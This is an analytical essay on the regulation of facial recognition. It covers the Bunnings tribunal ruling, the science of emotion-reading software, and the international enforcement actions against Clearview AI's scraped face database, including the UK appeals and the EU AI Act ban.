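Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware retailer, used facial recognition in 62 shops between 2018 and 2021 to find people with a history of violence, organised theft or other misconduct there. The system deleted unmatched faces after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology*. Australia's Privacy Commissioner nevertheless decided in November 2024 that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act. According to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, the Commissioner found that customers had not consented, that the signs were unclear and sometimes missing, and that scanning thousands of people to prevent retail crime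 was disproportionate.

On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, overturned the main finding. Under Australian law, a firm does not need consent if it reasonably believes that collecting the data is necessary to reduce a serious threat to safety or to act against unlawful activity. The tribunal considered whether the technology suited the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives existed and whether the benefits justified the intrusion, and it found for Bunnings on all three questions. Some of its reasons were specific to hardware shops, which are large, have several entrances and sell axes and drills that a customer could use as weapons.

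The tribunal agreed with the commissioner on other points. Bunnings had relied on slim notices at the entrance and a single poster inside, and Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* reports that these were insufficient for shops of that size. Bunnings should also have carried out a formal risk assessment. The tribunal held that a system collects personal data even if it keeps them for only a few milliseconds.

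#### Do these decisions refute the paper?

The New Zealand commissioner and the Australian tribunal both weighed the benefits, the intrusion and the alternatives, much as the Berlin Group recommends. They also had stronger facts before them than the Dutch authority did, including evidence of repeated violence and, in New Zealand, an independent evaluation.

The tribunal reversed the commissioner's decision on Bunnings, although both judged the same shops and software. Squire Patton Boggs attributes the reversal partly to the standard of proof. The commissioner had treated "reasonable belief" almost as a demand for proof, while the tribunal found it enough that Bunnings could reasonably think the system would help. The Berlin Group's position is closer to the commissioner's, because its necessity test for public places requires more than a firm's reasonable belief.

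Protecting staff from assault might count as the important public interest required under the test, but protecting stock is harder to justify on that ground, and both watchlists included thieves. According to Foodstuffs North Island, the evaluator now estimates that the system has reduced serious harmful behaviour by 13% and shoplifting by 23%, so the effect is larger on theft than on the violence that justifies the cameras.

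Neither country had the specific law on facial recognition that the group would require when these systems started. New Zealand has since moved closer to that requirement with its Biometric Processing Privacy Code of 2025. The decisions therefore don't undermine the paper's questions, but they reject its strict standard for private security. No trial can settle that disagreement because it is about values and law.

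Regulators have tried to keep the decisions narrow. New Zealand's was "not a green light", Warner reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Australia's commissioner, who did not appeal, used almost the same words in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*. Retailers have gone ahead anyway. Three supermarkets on New Zealand's South Island began their own trial in October 2025, the public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reported. On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would install facial recognition in most of its Australian shops, starting in South Australia in February 2027, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026). Kmart is still contesting a separate decision against it, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance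 on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

### Software that claims to read emotions

The Brazilian clothing chain Hering used facial analysis to record customers' reactions as they looked at its clothes. After a complaint from the consumer organisation Idec, the authorities fined Hering in 2020 for collecting the data without consent. The Berlin Group gives the fine as $58,700, but it was 58,700 Brazilian reais, or roughly 11,000 US dollars.

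The authorities did not need to decide whether the software could read the reactions correctly. The Berlin Group argues that emotion-reading systems "do not and cannot work" because they depend on the false assumptions that everyone expresses emotions in the same way and that expressions reliably reveal feelings.

The best evidence for this is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), which the group does not cite. In this review of decades of research, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry, and that they also scowled for other reasons, such as concentration. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 shoppers are angry and six of those 20 scowl, as do 5% of the other 980. A camera that detected scowls perfectly would pick out 55 people, 49 of whom were not angry.

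The strongest reply comes from much larger studies. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen and colleagues analysed six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to accompany similar situations in different regions. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Jeffrey Brooks and colleagues had 5,833 people in six countries imitate and interpret expressions. Their software found 28 dimensions of meaning, with strong evidence that 21 were universal. Cowen worked on both studies and founded Hume AI, which has sold software for measuring expressions.

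These results weaken the group's claim about cultural differences. They do not show that software can tell what a particular person feels, because the researchers measured situations and interpretations, and a customer may smile out of politeness. "Cannot work" is too sweeping for a retailer that only wants to know which of two shirts draws more smiles, since it might learn something useful. The phrase is fair when a guard wants to know whether one man is about to turn violent.

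The group's doubts about inferring character from faces are better supported than its doubts about inferring age. It compares software that claims to detect criminality or sexuality to phrenology, the old practice of judging character from the shape of the skull, and notes that a journal has retracted one study of "criminal tendency". It also calls the inference of age unproven, but in later tests, which NIST published in 2024, the best software estimated age from visa photos with an average error of about three years.

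The EU's ban is narrower than the group's claim would justify. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits using biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits. The ban on inferring emotions doesn't cover a shop that reads its customers' emotions, although the Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires the shop to tell people about them. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission says a supermarket may not track its employees' emotions but may, with safeguards, use such software to detect suspicious customers. Lawmakers limited the ban to work and education partly because of the imbalance of power there, which is also why the Berlin Group doubts consent at work. But they also cited the software's unreliability,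 which affects customers as much as employees.

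## Clearview AI and faces collected from the web

Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, has filled its database with anyone whose face appears on the public web, whereas a shop's watchlist contains people its staff have accused of something. The Berlin Group's paper discusses the company in only a few lines, in a passage on legal bans. Since the paper's publication, Clearview has become a test of whether data protection authorities can enforce their rules against a company on another continent.

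### How the service works

The most detailed public account of how Clearview collects faces comes from a British court case, the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). It describes automated programs that visit websites and copy the images they find. Clearview discards images without a face, makes a template of each remaining face, and stores similar templates close together to speed up searches. It also keeps the photo's web address, any caption, and, for photos from social media profiles, the name and description on the profile. The programs do not access password-protected pages. Some websites carry a file with instructions for such programs to stay away. Clearview's own general-purpose program follows these instructions, but some programs run by its contractors do not.

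A customer uploads a probe image, and the software compares the image's template with the whole database. It returns up to 120 photos, the most similar first, each with a link to the page it came from. A green circle marks a very close likeness, and an amber circle marks a weaker one. Clearview gives no percentage and leaves the customer to decide whether the photos show the same person. The customer can also set an alert for new photos of that face.

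Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, an article on the Czech news site Lupa.cz, reports that Clearview's database held about 20 billion images in October 2022 and more than 60 billion by May 2025. That is an average of more than seven for every person alive. *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*, a March 2026 note by the law firm Ashfords, also puts the total above 60 billion and lists the customers as police forces, government agencies, intelligence services and armed forces. In 2022 Clearview had clients in the United States, Brazil, Mexico, Panama and the Dominican Republic, some of them private contractors. That year, in settling an Illinois lawsuit, it agreed not to sell access to most private firms in the United States.

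### What a published photo permits

The Berlin Group states in a single sentence that publishing a photo "does not automatically implicate a legal basis" for processing the biometric data that software can extract from it. The group gives no reasons, but the principle follows from its demand for a legal basis at every stage. Clearview copies the photo, makes a template, stores it and compares it with each probe image. Someone who posts a holiday photo on a public profile has let strangers look at it but has not agreed to any of those steps. The person pictured may not even have posted the photo, since friends, newspapers and police forces also publish pictures of people.

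The GDPR makes a similar distinction. As Vlačihová explains, an ordinary photo becomes biometric data, subject to stricter rules, only when software extracts a template from it. Clearview's best argument under those rules would be the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the woman made only her photo public, not her template, and the exception doesn't cover photos that other people posted. Even if an exception applied, a company would still need an ordinary legal basis. The only plausible one is its legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the rights of the people in the photos. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, found that people who appear in online photos do not reasonably expect a company to use those photos to build a facial recognition system for the police.

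With the word "automatically", the group denies only that publication is itself a sufficient legal basis for searching public photos. It does not rule out that a legislature could supply one, for instance in a law on kidnapping investigations.

### The nine countries

The Berlin Group lists nine countries whose authorities had taken legal action. The table puts them in order of date.

| Date | Country | Action against | Finding | Sanction |
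|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Germany (Hamburg) | Clearview | No right to hold one complainant's biometric profile | Deletion of that profile; no fine |
| February 2021 | Canada | Clearview | Collected faces without consent and for an inappropriate purpose | Recommendation to stop and delete; binding orders from three provinces in December 2021 |
| February 2021 | Sweden | The police | Officers used the service unlawfully | Fine of 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) |
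| November 2021 | Australia | Clearview | Collected sensitive data without consent and by unfair means | Order to stop and delete; no fine |
| December 2021 | France | Clearview | No legal basis; failed to respect people's rights to see and delete their data | Order to stop and delete within two months |
| March 2022 | Italy | Clearview | No legal basis; people not informed | €20 million fine, ban and deletion order |
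| March 2022 | Belgium | The police | Officers used the service unlawfully | No fine |
| May 2022 | United Kingdom | Clearview | No lawful reason for collecting the data; people not informed | £7.5 million fine; order to stop and delete |
| July 2022 | Greece | Clearview | No legal basis; people not informed | €20 million fine, ban and deletion order |

The group wrongly describes all nine cases as actions against Clearview. The Swedish and Belgian cases concerned police officers who had used the service. They support a different part of the group's advice, that the customer needs a legal basis of its own. They also show that a regulator can enforce the rules much more easily against its own country's police than against a company in New York.

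The group also gets the order of events wrong. It writes that the European Parliament's resolution of October 2021, which also called for a ban on private face databases like Clearview's, came "on the heels of" these actions. Only the German, Canadian and Swedish actions came before the resolution, and the other six came after it.

The Berlin Group reported these nine actions, all of which came before the London meeting, but did not cause or coordinate them. The British and Australian regulators ran a joint investigation outside the group, as did four Canadian regulators. The actions show that the principle on published photos had wide support among regulators before the group wrote it down. However, five of the seven authorities that acted against Clearview itself were applying the GDPR or its British copy, which makes their agreement less striking.

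### Fines without payment

The CNIL fined Clearview €20 million in October 2022, a month before the London meeting, and added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied. The group mentions neither penalty. The Dutch authority imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, in September 2024, and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued.

Vlačihová puts the European total above €100 million and concludes that Europe regulates without enforcing. No EU authority is known to have collected any of the money. Clearview has not appointed a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires of foreign companies, which makes it hard even to deliver a decision to it. The Greek authority tried to deliver one and failed. Australia's privacy commissioner announced in August 2024 that she would take no further action against Clearview.

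In October 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets countries add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so. Managers who can ignore a European fine while in New York may take the risk of arrest in Europe more seriously. But a complaint is only a request to prosecutors, who may decline it.

Canadian courts have produced clearer results, but one ruling raised a serious difficulty for the principle on published photos. In December 2024 the Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld the province's order, rejecting Clearview's argument that a province cannot regulate an American company. In May 2025 an Alberta court agreed that Alberta's law applied to Clearview but found part of it unconstitutional. The law let firms use public information without consent from sources such as magazines, books and newspapers,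 but not from the web in general, so an ordinary search engine would have needed the consent of everyone in its index. The court held that this violated freedom of expression and struck out the limiting words, though firms must still have a reasonable purpose.

A rule against copying public photos can cover services that hardly anyone wants to ban. The Berlin Group's principle is less open to this objection because it concerns the extraction of biometric data, and a search engine can index a photo by its caption without measuring the face.

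### The British fine

Clearview has fought hardest in Britain. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined it £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it already had. Clearview appealed, arguing among other things that the commissioner had no jurisdiction over it.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, ruled for Clearview. It found that the company's work was connected with monitoring people in the UK, so the law could apply to it abroad. But it held that work for foreign police and security agencies fell outside the law's subject matter. Clearview's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, said the ruling "vindicated the common-sense position" that the commissioner had no jurisdiction, according to The Record's *UK ICO to appeal court decision Clearview AI*.

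The commissioner appealed to the Upper Tribunal and won on three of four grounds in October 2025. The ground that failed concerned a trial in 2019 and 2020 in which British organisations ran 721 searches. The commissioner had not properly argued it before the lower tribunal. The judges decided that the commissioner had the power to impose the fine, and sent the case back for the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the penalty was right. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* overstated the ruling by describing the fine as restored.

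That hearing may never take place. The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December.

### Does Clearview monitor anyone?

A company with no base in Britain falls under the UK's version of the GDPR if its use of personal data is "related to" monitoring how people in the UK behave. Clearview says it monitors nobody because its computers sort faces by their measurements, not by what people are doing, and no employee looks at the results. The First-tier Tribunal accepted this, reasoning that a description of behaviour needs a verb, whereas a name or a hair colour only helps identify someone.

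The Upper Tribunal took a much broader view of monitoring. A security camera in a hotel lobby monitors the guests even if nobody ever watches the recording, because the hotel makes the recording in case someone needs it later. The judges also looked at the photos Clearview had collected of one man, which showed him smoking, drinking, performing music, holding a large amount of cash and carrying a handgun, and included more than one police mugshot. Clearview had all this sorted and ready before any customer searched for him. The judges did not think it mattered that Clearview had sorted the photos by face, since anyone who wants to monitor people will organise the information by person.

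The comparison with a hotel camera is imperfect because a camera records whatever happens in front of it, while Clearview gathers photographs that other people chose to take and publish. If collecting such photographs were enough to count as monitoring, a newspaper's picture archive might count too. The judges avoided this result by considering the purpose of the collection. Clearview arranged its material by person and marketed it to investigators as a way to learn about people. A newspaper archive without a face search would not fit that description.

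The Upper Tribunal also held that Clearview would be covered even if only its customers did the monitoring, because "related to" monitoring includes supplying others who do it. Clearview replied that courts should read laws with effects abroad narrowly, and that a supplier cannot know what its customers do with the results. But its barrister conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" if the words had their ordinary meaning. The judges gave them that meaning because the legislators had expressly extended the law to foreign companies. Clearview's marketing showed that it knew in general what its customers wanted.

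Clearview's last argument on this point was that police in countries such as Panama rarely use its service to look for British people. Yet every search compares the probe image with the whole database, including the British faces in it. The judges held that proportionality might matter when a tribunal reviews the penalty, but not when it decides whether the commissioner has any power to act.

### Working for foreign police

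Clearview's argument about sovereignty is better. Both sides agree that British data protection law does not govern foreign police forces, such as Brazil's. Clearview says that when a Brazilian officer uploads a photo and the company searches for it, the two acts are "two sides of the same coin". On this argument, a British order that changes the database would also change a tool of the Brazilian police, so Britain would be regulating them indirectly.

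The Upper Tribunal answered that the company and the officer do separate things, since Clearview collects and sorts the faces long before any officer uploads a photo. Clearview is a private company that sells a service, and it did not claim to be the agent of any state. Some of its customers were also private contractors, and Clearview had not shown that these contractors exercised state authority. Privacy International, a campaign group that took part in the case, also warns in *Clearview and the long arm of the law* of a gap in which the law exempts both the company, because it serves a state, and the state, because it relies on a company.

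Clearview's point still has some practical merit. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview estimated in 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location data, so it cannot easily tell which faces belong to UK residents. After the Illinois settlement it blocked photos tagged as taken in that state, but such a filter misses photos without location data. If Clearview could obey the British order only by deleting nearly everything, foreign police would lose the tool. But the company created this difficulty by collecting faces indiscriminately, and it would be strange to exempt a database from the law because it is too large to sort.

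The Court of Appeal may not have to settle the argument about sovereignty. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) relies on Privacy International's written submission, an opponent's account of Clearview's case. According to that submission, the court must dismiss the appeal if it finds that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. Clearview's service to foreign states would matter only if the company won on that point.

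### The European ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned Clearview's method of collection. It prohibits the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage. Under the GDPR, regulators had to consider each possible legal basis and exception before they could call the practice unlawful. The AI Act bans it outright, so a company cannot rely on consent or a legitimate interest. The maximum fine is also higher, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €20 million or 4% under the GDPR. The Berlin Group had left open whether a law might permit such collection, but EU law now rules it out when the scraping is untargeted.

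The ban does not stop an investigator from gathering photos of one particular suspect. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it also does not cover collections of faces that developers use only to train AI models, without identifying anyone.

A more serious limit is that the AI Act applies to a foreign company mainly if it sells its system in the EU or if someone uses the results there. A search by Brazilian police for a suspect in Brazil may meet neither condition, even though the database contains the faces of millions of Europeans. The GDPR would cover that search if European courts interpreted it as the Upper Tribunal did. The new ban therefore adds the least protection outside the EU, where Clearview does most of its business, and it does not make fines easier to collect.

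*Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a Clearview prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates. Clearview has maintained in court that its customers, rather than Clearview, do any monitoring. This argument would be harder to make if Clearview's own software compiled the profile, although the pending appeal concerns the service as it stood in 2022.

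The Berlin Group advises against combining facial data with other sources unless strictly necessary, but the prototype would do so routinely. Customers now see a row of photos and can compare each with the probe image. The prototype could also make mistakes harder to notice, because a detailed profile of the wrong person might look as convincing as a profile of the right one.
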